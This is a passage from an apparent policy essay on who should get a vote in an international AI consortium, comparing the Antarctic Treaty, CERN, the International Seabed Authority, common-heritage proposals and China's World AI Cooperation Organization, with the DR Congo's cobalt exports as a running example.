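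India proposed a UN discussion of Antarctica in 1956 and 1958, but by 1984 it had reversed its position. That year it chaired the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, and Malaysia wanted the movement to support a special UN committee on Antarctica. Hayashi reports that the movement declined, mainly because India and Argentina were opposed. Argentina had been a consultative party from the start, so a newly gained vote cannot explain its opposition. India had sent its first expedition to Antarctica before Mahathir's speech and would probably have applied for a vote anyway.

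In December 1991 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on Antarctica by 94 votes to none, with seven abstentions and 65 states not voting (*Question of Antarctica*, 1991). Malaysia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) voted for it. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Ecuador, India, Peru and Uruguay, which all had votes under the Antarctic Treaty by then, did not vote at the UN. Seven years earlier Peru, which did not yet have a treaty vote, had asked for a larger role in the mining talks. Of five other developing countries that belonged to the treaty without a vote, Colombia, Guatemala and Papua New Guinea supported the resolution, while Cuba and North Korea did not vote on it.

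States with a vote in the treaty therefore tended to stay silent at the UN, while members without one often did not. The numbers are small, and the consultative parties had coordinated their refusal to take part. Still, the pattern suggests that admitting objectors to the voting group divided them more than it answered their objections. Admission met the complaint that rich states kept the group to themselves, but it did nothing for the countries Malaysia had spoken for, which could not afford an Antarctic programme.

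Admitting India, China and Brazil also made the consultative parties more representative by population. In 2021 the consultative parties had 55 per cent of the world's people, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. Without those three countries the figure would have been about 17 per cent. But South Africa is the only African party, consultative or not, listed in *Antarctic Treaty*, published by the Antarctic tour operators' association, IAATO. In the 1980s, during apartheid, other African states wanted South Africa expelled.

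Malaysia's campaign faded slowly. In 1991 the treaty parties signed the protocol banning mining, which removed the prospect that had worried outsiders most, and from 2002 they invited Malaysia to their meetings as an observer. Mahathir eventually recommended that Malaysia join, according to *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*. In 2005 the General Assembly stopped scheduling debates on the subject, acting on Malaysia's own amendments, as Beck (2006) recounts in *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 but still has no vote.

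Beck's later *Antarctica and the United Nations* (2017) concludes that the debates mainly reaffirmed the treaty system. The debates probably also made the system more open. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank that opposed Malaysia's campaign, says in *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* that the parties took steps to make the treaty more accessible. Outsiders gained more information and could attend meetings, but the consultative parties still made all the decisions.

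### Paying without voting at CERN

CERN's 25 member states vote in its Council, but its 11 associate members do not, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Associate members may attend all Council sessions except closed ones, while observers may attend only open sessions. Japan and the United States are observers. Voss (2012), of CERN's international relations office, described observer status as "honorary", with few other benefits or obligations.

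According to *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017), an associate member of CERN must pay at least 10 per cent of what it would owe as a full member, and no less than 1 million Swiss francs a year. Its scientists can apply for temporary posts and its companies can bid for contracts, but CERN limits both according to how much the country pays. An associate on the way to full membership starts by paying at least 25 per cent, and its payments then rise.

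Some of CERN's associate members pay more than countries with votes. India will pay 18.9 million francs for 2026, according to CERN, while Estonia, which can vote, will pay 2.1 million. India pays more than 11 of the 25 full members. If its contribution is the 10 per cent minimum for associates, full membership would cost it about 189 million francs, more than any member except Germany pays. India would then be saving about 170 million francs a year by doing without a vote, and the members avoid sharing control, so neither side has much reason to hurry towards full membership.

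Israel, Romania, Serbia, Estonia and Slovenia all became full members of CERN between 2014 and 2025, but Cyprus did not. It applied for membership in 2009 and in 2016 became an associate on the way to full membership, a stage that normally lasts two to five years. A CERN task force found that Cyprus met most of the criteria but needed a larger community of physicists. Cyprus then asked to become an ordinary associate instead, and the Council agreed in March 2025, according to its *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). The Council decided this in a closed session, which associates cannot attend.

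CERN's experiments, like Intelsat's telephone service, rarely harm people in non-member states, so a state without a vote misses little more than a say in which machine CERN builds next.

### AI safety institutes and a two-track summit

In 2024, governments also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of institutes that test advanced AI models. Its first members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's AI Office. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names.

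Kenya is the only African country in the network of AI safety institutes. It joined even though the Oxford count found no AI data centres there. The institutes share methods and run joint tests. In 2025 they tested language models in ten languages, including Swahili, which people speak in both Kenya and the Congo. But the network does not decide what companies build or release, so membership gives neither Kenya nor any other country a vote on those decisions.

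Kenya might fare less well at the AI summits. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing the summits into two tracks in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, and the proposal circulated again in January 2026. Track 1 would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI. Track 2, open to more countries, would cover AI's benefits to the public and its wider effects on society.

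The suggested members of Track 1 are the EU and 15 states, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All of them took part in the first summit, at Bletchley in 2023. Thirteen other countries that Britain invited to that summit, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Indonesia, would no longer take part in the main discussions. Leading AI companies would join Track 1, perhaps as observers, so they could hear discussions that those 13 countries could not.

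Track 1 countries would also choose each summit's host from among themselves. Hosting would rotate between regions, but no African or Latin American country could host unless the Track 1 list changed. The proposal includes a periodic review of the criteria for Track 1, such as a country's AI capabilities, expert talent and regulation.

Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group can reach agreements that a large one cannot, and that poorer countries already discuss the broader issues in global bodies. The UN's Global Dialogue, which has no power to make rules, lends some support to the first argument. But Track 1 would include talks on risks that cross borders, and Track 2 countries would be exposed to those risks without taking part in the talks.

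### When a lesser status leads to a vote

| Status | What it gives | What it leaves out | Route to a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consultative party, Antarctic Treaty | Meetings, research results, notice of expeditions | Decisions, inspections, amendments | Enough research, and consent from all 29 voting parties |
| Associate on the way to membership, CERN | Most Council meetings, some jobs and contracts | Votes, closed sessions | Meeting the criteria, then a Council decision |
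| Ordinary associate, CERN | Much the same, usually for a smaller payment | Votes, closed sessions | Changing to the other kind of associate first |
| Observer, CERN | Open Council sessions | Nearly everything else | Becoming an associate first |
| Track 2, proposed for the summits | Talks on public benefits and wider effects | Advanced AI, choice of hosts | Meeting the Track 1 criteria |

A lesser status is most likely to lead to a vote if the charter states what an applicant must do, sets a date for the decision and gives no single member a veto. CERN's route for future members comes close, and most countries that took it got a vote. The Antarctic route lacks all three features, and Canada has been waiting for a vote since 2021.

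Associate status is more likely to become permanent when the applicant already contributes money or prefers to pay the lower fee. Both partly apply to India at CERN. A consortium could prevent this by promoting any associate to full membership once it had met published criteria for three years, unless two thirds of the members objected. Members would then have to organise a majority to block a promotion, whereas under the Antarctic Treaty one objection is enough.

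Associate status could also bind the Congo to limits on AI training that it had no vote on, as Forethought's plan would bind non-members. The charter would at least have to let it leave without a penalty, since a right to withdraw would mean little if leaving meant losing access to AI chips.

### The Congo as an associate

The Congo is not a member, associate or observer at CERN and has no cooperation agreement with it. Suppose it joined the consortium as an associate on CERN's terms. CERN's members pay in proportion to national income, and the Congo has 0.07 per cent of world output. If every country joined and the consortium cost $100 billion a year, the Congo's full contribution would be about $70 million and an associate's minimum $7 million. A vote would therefore cost it another $63 million a year, which is little compared with its billions in cobalt exports. The Congo should pay this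 if the members allowed it to, but CERN's experience with Cyprus suggests that they might ask for a larger scientific community first.

As an associate, the Congo would probably learn of the cobalt substitute too late, because members would discuss a recipe worth billions in a closed session. The Antarctic duty to give notice would serve the Congo better, since notice must go to every party, including those that don't attend the meeting. Six months' notice would cover half of the yearly cobalt quota, 48,300 tonnes worth about $2.5 billion at December 2025 prices. The government could use the time to sign long contracts, revise its budget and negotiate with lenders.

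Members that buy cobalt would object to this, because Congolese sellers would know that the price was about to fall and the buyers might not. The consortium would probably make the Congo promise to keep the news secret and not to trade on it. The Congo would then have time to adjust its budget, but it could not use the news to sell at the old price. The news might also leak, which would make the price fall at once.

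The right to speak would matter most if the consortium decided by consensus, because the Congo would have to convince only one voting member that the release should wait. If votes were allocated by compute, the Congo would have to convince the United States. The UNAIDS NGOs also influence texts without a vote, and China's new AI organization has a place for observers.

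## The deep seabed as common heritage

International law calls the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". Every state that joins the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a vote in the body that manages it, even if the state has no coast, whereas newcomers to the Antarctic Treaty must earn a vote. Several writers want to give AI a status similar to the seabed's. If a shared advisory AI had that status, the Democratic Republic of the Congo could claim a vote without contributing any money or compute.

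### Four elements

Lawyers disagree about the details of the doctrine, but most versions have four elements:

1. No state, company or person may own the resource or claim sovereignty over it.
2. All states manage it together.
3. All states share the benefits, with particular regard for developing countries.
4. States may use it only for peaceful purposes.

The doctrine requires common management but leaves the voting rule open.

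Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, brought the idea to the General Assembly in November 1967. He was concerned with nodules, potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the ocean floor. He cited an estimate that the Pacific nodules held enough cobalt for 200,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years' supply on land. Pardo feared that technically advanced countries would divide up the seabed and put weapons on it, and he proposed an international agency to act as trustee for everyone.

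In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted for the declaration and gave up little by doing so, because no company could yet mine the deep seabed. The preamble to the Law of the Sea Convention builds on the declaration.

The Convention made the principle binding on its parties. IMOA's *Article 136*, a reprint by a Philippine maritime institute, includes the main ownership rule, which is that all rights in the seabed's resources belong to "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

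### How the Authority votes

The Authority, based in Jamaica, has about 170 members. Each has one vote in its Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states for four-year terms, according to the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4. The Authority*. The Council approves mining contracts and drafts the rules for miners. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most substantive decisions need two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one of four "chambers" can block them.

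| Chamber | Members | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the same metals from land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries with special-interest or regional seats | Roughly 20 | About 11 |

Developed countries with regional seats take part in the two-thirds vote but belong to no chamber.

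The Seabed Council requires support in only one count, unlike a double majority such as the Global Fund's, which requires it in both. A chamber that abstains or splits evenly therefore does not block a proposal, but three states in a small chamber can defeat one that the other 33 members support.

### The price of winning over industrial states

The chambers date from 1994. Most industrial states objected to the original Convention, and the United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign it. By 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but almost all came from developing countries. The Authority was about to open with few members able to fund it or mine the seabed. After four years of talks, governments replaced many of the original terms through the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*.

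| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | Largest consumer of the metals | Largest economy on the day the treaty took effect |
| Seabed production | A ceiling, to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
| Mining technology | Miners had to offer theirs to the Authority's own mining company | The company buys on the open market |
| Financing that company | Members had to pay for its first mine | No duty to pay |
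| Review of the system | A conference could eventually impose changes by a three-quarters vote | No such conference |

The agreement does not name the country with the reserved seat, but only the United States fits the description. Because the date is fixed, China could not take the seat even if its economy became the largest. The Council has 36 members but can adopt mining rules and amendments to the seabed regime only by consensus, so in that seat the United States could block either alone. To block most other decisions, it would need two allies in the consumers' chamber.

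The agreement also weakened the Assembly, where all states are equal. The Assembly can accept the Council's recommendations or send them back on budgets and on anything else the Council also deals with, but it cannot substitute its own decision.

Germany joined in 1994, Japan and France in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. The United States' provisional membership ended in 1998, and it now attends as an observer.

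Developing countries gave up the production ceiling, the right to technology and much of the Assembly's power, and the United States, the country they most wanted to attract, stayed out. They did get an Authority that nearly all other industrial states belong to and help fund, which was probably worth the concessions. But they could have bargained better. The agreement could take effect only after 40 states had accepted it, including at least five developed countries with an early stake in seabed mining, and the United States did not have to be one of them. Outsiders negotiating with the founders of a consortium could make each concession depend on ratification by the country that asked for it.

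### What the Congo could block at the Authority

The Congo ratified the Convention in 1989. As the world's largest cobalt producer, it is an obvious candidate for the exporters' chamber, where at least two of the four seats must go to developing countries that depend on these exports. If two other members of the chamber voted with it, the Congo could block most ordinary decisions, including approval of a mining contract that the Authority's expert commission had not recommended. As a Council member, it could block new mining rules by itself.

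The Council automatically approves a contract that the commission recommends, normally after 60 days, unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investor states could save the contract by voting for it. The exporters' chamber can therefore prevent a rejection but cannot force one, which does not help a country that wants less mining. The Congo would have the same problem with an advisor whose recipes went out automatically.

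Blocking the rules may not stop mining either. If a state asks the Council to finish the rules on behalf of a company, the Council has two years to do so. After that, it must consider the company's application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru made such a request in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and the Council missed the deadline in 2023.

A country without a Council seat can send a representative when the Council considers "a matter particularly affecting it", but the representative cannot vote. A consortium could easily copy this rule, which would at least guarantee the Congo a hearing.

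Seabed mining could cost the Congo a lot. A project that raised 3 million tonnes of dry nodules a year, with a typical cobalt content of 0.2 per cent, would produce about 6,000 tonnes of cobalt. That is 2 per cent of what the world mined in 2025, but a dozen such projects would add nearly a quarter to world supply. The 1994 agreement promises help to developing countries whose export earnings suffer seriously as a result. The money would come from a fund that relies on donations and on whatever miners' payments remain after the Authority has covered its running costs. Nobody is mining commercially yet, so the fund receives no royalties.

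An advisor's owners could afford a better fund. The Congo's cobalt output in 2024 was worth less than half a per cent of what the world now spends each year on AI infrastructure and equipment. But a fund that relied on the advisor's earnings might still be empty when the advisor first gave a harmful answer, so the founders would need to pay in at the start.

The Authority's chambers would be harder to copy. Seabed mining threatens exporters of a few metals, whom negotiators could identify in advance. An advisor could find a substitute for cobalt this year and for vanilla or call-centre workers the next. A permanent chamber of cobalt exporters would not protect Madagascar's vanilla exports or the Philippines' call centres. The consortium would need a chamber whose members changed with each answer, for instance the states expected to lose more than 1 per cent of their export income. Members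 would argue over who should estimate those losses.

### Mining without the Authority

The United States is not a member of the Authority, but a 1980 American law allows its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to speed up its licensing. Within days The Metals Company, which Nauru had sponsored at the Authority, applied through its American subsidiary.

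Other companies followed. In June, Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that the agency had found an application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. to be in "substantial compliance" with its requirements. By October 2026, companies had sought or received American rights to large parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field, which lies between Hawaii and Mexico. Together these areas were about half the size of those the Authority had designated for mining there in 25 years, according to an analysis by the news site Mongabay, published in The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or is reserving for developing countries. No other country is known to accept such applications on its own.

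NOAA then certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first to get that far under Trump. Conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued in September, alleging that the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

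On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That month the American government also sold mining leases off American Samoa, days after a court ruled against the process (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). Those leases cover the country's own waters, where the International Seabed Authority has no jurisdiction.

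The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, and that a treaty it never joined cannot take this freedom away. The Authority rejects the argument, and the Convention forbids its parties to recognise rights acquired outside the system. A miner needs ships, smelters and buyers, and many of these are in countries that belong to the Authority. Those countries could make unauthorised mining expensive by refusing the metal, but it is unclear whether they would. If they accepted it, the Congo would face new competition in the cobalt market, and the mining company would pay nothing into the fund meant to compensate the Congo.

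### Proposals for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, Khong and Mon (2023) propose extending the doctrine to AI by freeing its basic components from intellectual property rights, so that people everywhere can experiment with them. This would give outsiders access to the components but no say in what the most capable system does.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how groups can govern training text, model weights and pooled compute in common. It discusses the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that users will ruin a shared resource, because each gains from taking more and bears only part of the damage. It also discusses the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that many communities have successfully managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems under their own rules. But those communities could exclude outsiders. A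 consortium of nine rich states could run its advisor as this kind of commons and still exclude the Congo, so a commons in Ostrom's sense offers outsiders much less than common heritage does.

Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) argues that humanity should control AI and share in its profits, because companies trained it on creative work from around the world. It describes US Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, payable in stock, as reasonable compensation. But the stock would go to the US government, so most of humanity would receive none of it.

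Others, including China's leaders, call AI an international public good. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. A published cobalt recipe would qualify, but the advisor would not, because its computing time is limited and its owners could turn users away.

### Does the doctrine fit an advisor?

The claim about training is largely accurate. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on text that included web pages, books and Wikipedia, according to Bot Populi's *LLM Extractivism and the Politics of the Knowledge Commons*. A widely used image collection contains more than 5 billion pictures and captions taken from the web.

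But the seabed comparison supports a vote less than it first appears to. Under the Authority's rules, a licensed miner owns the nodules it brings up and pays for the right to take them. If human writing is like the seabed, a trained model is like the refined metal, and the company that made it owes humanity a royalty but not a seat on its board. Much of the writing also has individual authors, whom companies could pay directly. Dividing the royalty by contribution would give the Congo very little, because far more of the web's text is in English than in any other language, and very little is in Lingala.

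The advisor's worldwide effects are a better argument for a vote than the text it learned from, since the Congo would lose its cobalt market whatever that text was. But American interest rates also affect everyone, and people don't consider the US Federal Reserve common heritage. A country harmed by the advisor can ask for a vote because of that harm, without having to show that it owns a share of the advisor.

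Owners would answer that they built the advisor, whereas nobody made the seabed. In 1970 no state had to hand over a mine it had already paid for. A declaration covering today's models would take property from companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and their governments would probably have to compensate them. This objection is much weaker for an advisor that states have yet to build, because its founders could write common-heritage status into the charter. They might find the bar on military use harder to accept than the loss of ownership, since some governments would want the advisor partly for defence.

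Another difference is that people can copy software. A nodule that one company sells is gone for everyone else, but a model's weights can run in Kinshasa and California at the same time. Common heritage rules mostly divide up something scarce, but free copies of an ordinary model would serve poor countries better than a share in an authority. But free copies of a superhuman advisor could also reach people who wanted to build weapons, and anyone who could afford the hardware could ask it for a cobalt substitute without a vote by any board.

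The scarce resource would be compute, and the Authority's rules offer a model for sharing it. A company applying for a mining site must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one for developing countries or for its own mining company. The applicant has no reason to offer a bad half, because it does not know which half it will get. A consortium could likewise set aside part of every member's computing time for countries without data centres. A tenth might be acceptable, but half would be too much to ask, because idle chips are expensive, whereas unused seabed costs a miner almost nothing.

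The most serious difficulty is getting states to consent. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not. Many more states have joined the seabed regime, but the United States is now licensing seabed mining outside it.

The United States would need less foreign help to run an advisory AI than to mine the seabed, because American companies could run the AI at home and sell its answers to American customers. The companies would still need foreign chips, so the Congo would have to persuade the few governments that control the supply to export chips only if countries like the Congo got votes. Those governments would also want to protect their own seats.

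## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the competition for the Global South

China, which designs its own AI chips and models, has offered developing countries a vote in a new intergovernmental body, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO owns no AI model, so it could not run a shared advisory AI. But its founding agreement shows which decisions a leading AI power is willing to share with countries that have little compute.

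### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

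The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the ratification and said the organization had 38 founding members (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*).

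China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported from the same press conference. The agreement takes effect only after three countries ratify it. President Xi Jinping announced in July that the organization had come into being, but on 9 November the agreement still needed two more ratifications, and most of the "founding members" had only signed it.

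### What the founding agreement provides

The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) analyzed the agreement article by article. The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. All member states sit on the Council and elect its chair at a yearly meeting, taking fair regional balance into account. The agreement does not specify the chair's powers.

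The Council can meet when two thirds of the members attend. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The rule includes no voting weights, so each state apparently has one vote.

| Members | Present and voting | Votes to pass | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 26 | 13 |
| 38 | 26 (the minimum) | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 (the minimum) | 2 | 1 |

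The last row is possible because three ratifications are enough for the organization to start. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. Once all 38 states have ratified, 13 could block a decision by staying away, since the Council could not meet without them.

China would have one vote in WAICO, the same as Lesotho, or 2.6 per cent of the total. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded, China has 26 per cent of the votes and a veto. But that bank lends out China's money, and WAICO's Council controls nothing comparable. China's acceptance of one vote in WAICO is weak evidence that it would accept one vote in decisions about its best AI.

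Members pay yearly dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. That scale has ten classes, with an extra class for the least developed countries, so a poor member's dues should be small. WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and may earn income from its projects. The Council has to approve each outside contribution, and no contribution may alter the organization's purposes. A Chinese technology company could legally pay for most of the work, and the members would have to decide whether its money came with too much influence.

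Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member can leave after a year's notice. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

### Who joined and who stayed out

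SESEC names the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July. Sixteen are in Asia, where SESEC counts Russia, 13 are in Africa, five are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three are in Europe. About three quarters of the signatories, including Ethiopia, Pakistan and Cuba, were among the 118 states that the UN's advisory body had found in none of the seven AI initiatives it reviewed. Some 90 of the 118 are still outside both the new organization and those initiatives.

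The 37 members have roughly two fifths of the world's land and people, less than the nearly half given in a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats. China alone accounts for over 40 per cent of the members' population.

No country from North America or the European Union had signed, nor had Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. Several large developing countries had not signed either, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. Seven of the ten BRICS countries had signed, all but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The Republic of the Congo had signed, but its larger neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had not.

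China is still recruiting members for the World AI Cooperation Organization. In November its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited "more Mekong countries" to join, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026*. Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Vietnam had already signed, leaving only Thailand.

### What China offers

According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China has outlined plans to provide about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xi also promised an AI system for weather warnings.

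The Democratic Republic of the Congo belongs to the African Union, so its officials might get training without their government joining WAICO. India could likewise benefit through BRICS. This makes the offer more generous but gives governments less reason to join WAICO.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are worth far more than the training places. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third in one comparison of models in August 2026, behind two from Anthropic, and cost much less to use than the leading American models. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. A service for a whole country would need many more chips, but a government could run one copy for a small fraction of the $10 billion or more that a board seat would cost under Forethought's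 plan.

A government can keep using weights it has downloaded even if the supplier withdraws them, but it can lose access to a rented model. China may stop supplying new weights, however. According to Chatham House, the Financial Times reported that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their weights. A ban would leave existing users with models that fell further behind each year.

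Chinese companies could also stop releasing free models for lack of money. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Central European research institute, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes open weights as a strategy to make Chinese models the global default. She says nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download, and doubts that the companies will have the money to keep competing. A ministry that built its services on free Chinese models would depend on companies that may one day need to charge for them.

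### What the United States offers

The American offer is mainly commercial. Three days before Li's speech in July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an AI export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and federal agencies can support them with loans and guarantees. In December 2025, the United States also founded Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain from minerals to chips. Singapore joined at the start, and India and the United Arab Emirates followed in early 2026.

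In December 2025 the Congo signed a separate strategic partnership with Washington that gives American investors an early chance at some of its mineral projects. None of these arrangements gives a foreign government a vote over an American model.

Joining the American partnership does not guarantee a country access to advanced chips. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export them to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a higher risk that the chips would end up in China. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, a reporter described the rule and the spokesman called it economic coercion. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore and Thailand had not, and Singapore had also joined the American partnership.

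The United States relaxed its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. For a time it also required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, as Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European institute, notes in the CEIAS collection. She thinks such policy changes could make China look like the more predictable partner. China would lose that advantage if it restricted downloads of Chinese models.

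The two offers also depend on each other. A country that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. It would probably want Nvidia's, and Nvidia needs American permission to sell them in some countries. Brazil, for example, could have free access to Kimi K3's weights and still have to wait for Washington to license the chips.

### A seat, a set of standards or an aid programme

WAICO gives an equal vote to many countries that had no part in earlier AI initiatives. If all 38 members voted, the 13 African signatories together would be just enough to block a decision. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI, by comparison, is open to every state but cannot make rules.

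WAICO's members may vote only on limited subjects. The agreement lists functions such as matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, building skills, coordinating standards and supporting open-source work, all in civilian AI. Members could vote on who joins and how to spend the budget, but they would have no say over which models Chinese companies build, what those models refuse to answer or whether foreigners may download them. The reported talks about downloads involved Chinese agencies and companies, although the result could matter more to WAICO's poorer members than anything on the Council's agenda. Intersputnik's members similarly had equal votes while the Soviet Union had the satellites.

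Michael Caster, who follows China for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, told CEIAS that the organization is part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. He expects them to spread "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control its internet without interference from human rights law. He argues that they can do this by training officials and bringing governments together, even if they never replace existing institutions.

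Some of the evidence supports him. A Chinese official said in 2025 that the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding guidelines without a new treaty. That is less certain, because the agreement refers to aligning rules and building consensus, which sounds more like recommending standards than imposing them.

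China could not pass a standard alone, since it would need 25 other votes if all 38 members took part. But it would have the advantages of hosting, and its companies would understand the technical details better than most delegates. Blablová suggests that norms may spread through infrastructure rather than documents. A tax office that builds its system on a Chinese model also takes on that model's safety tests and its way of handling sensitive subjects, without anybody voting on them. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, and that the organization could help by pushing for stricter tests.

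Blablová sees the organization mostly as a "container" for aid that China already gave to individual countries, and so far the evidence fits this reading better than the others. In its November statement, the foreign ministry referred to practical cooperation and capacity building, and SESEC lists capacity building as the first priority. With one ratification out of three, the Council could not yet have adopted a standard. The first guidelines it considers will be a better test of Caster's argument, especially if the African or Southeast Asian members ask for changes and get them.

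Blablová expects the organization to benefit China too, by giving it a steady group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new customers for Chinese AI. Governments in the Global South presumably know this, and some may accept it in exchange for training and cheap models.

### What two suppliers can do for a state without compute

Competition helps a country with no AI data centres most when the country is bargaining over access. Suppose a rented American model is worth 100 points to a health ministry and a Chinese open-weight model is worth 70. If the American model were the only one, its supplier could attach conditions that reduced the model's value to the ministry by almost 100 points, such as high prices or a promise to buy no Chinese equipment. If the ministry can download the Chinese model for free, it will refuse conditions that reduce the value by more than 30, so it gets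 a better deal from the American company without using the Chinese model.

This works only if the Chinese model stays good. If Beijing stopped the downloads and the old model's value to the ministry fell from 70 points to 20, the American supplier could raise its conditions to 80 points.

Competition between suppliers helps countries much less in getting a vote than in getting access. An extra customer brings a supplier income at little cost, but an extra voter reduces its control and would lead other countries to ask for a vote too. The supplier would share control only if losing the country to its rival would be worse. A government with few chips and little money to spend on AI can't threaten a loss that large by itself. Cold War rivalry helped African and Asian states enlarge the Security Council, but they also had a large bloc of votes in the General Assembly.

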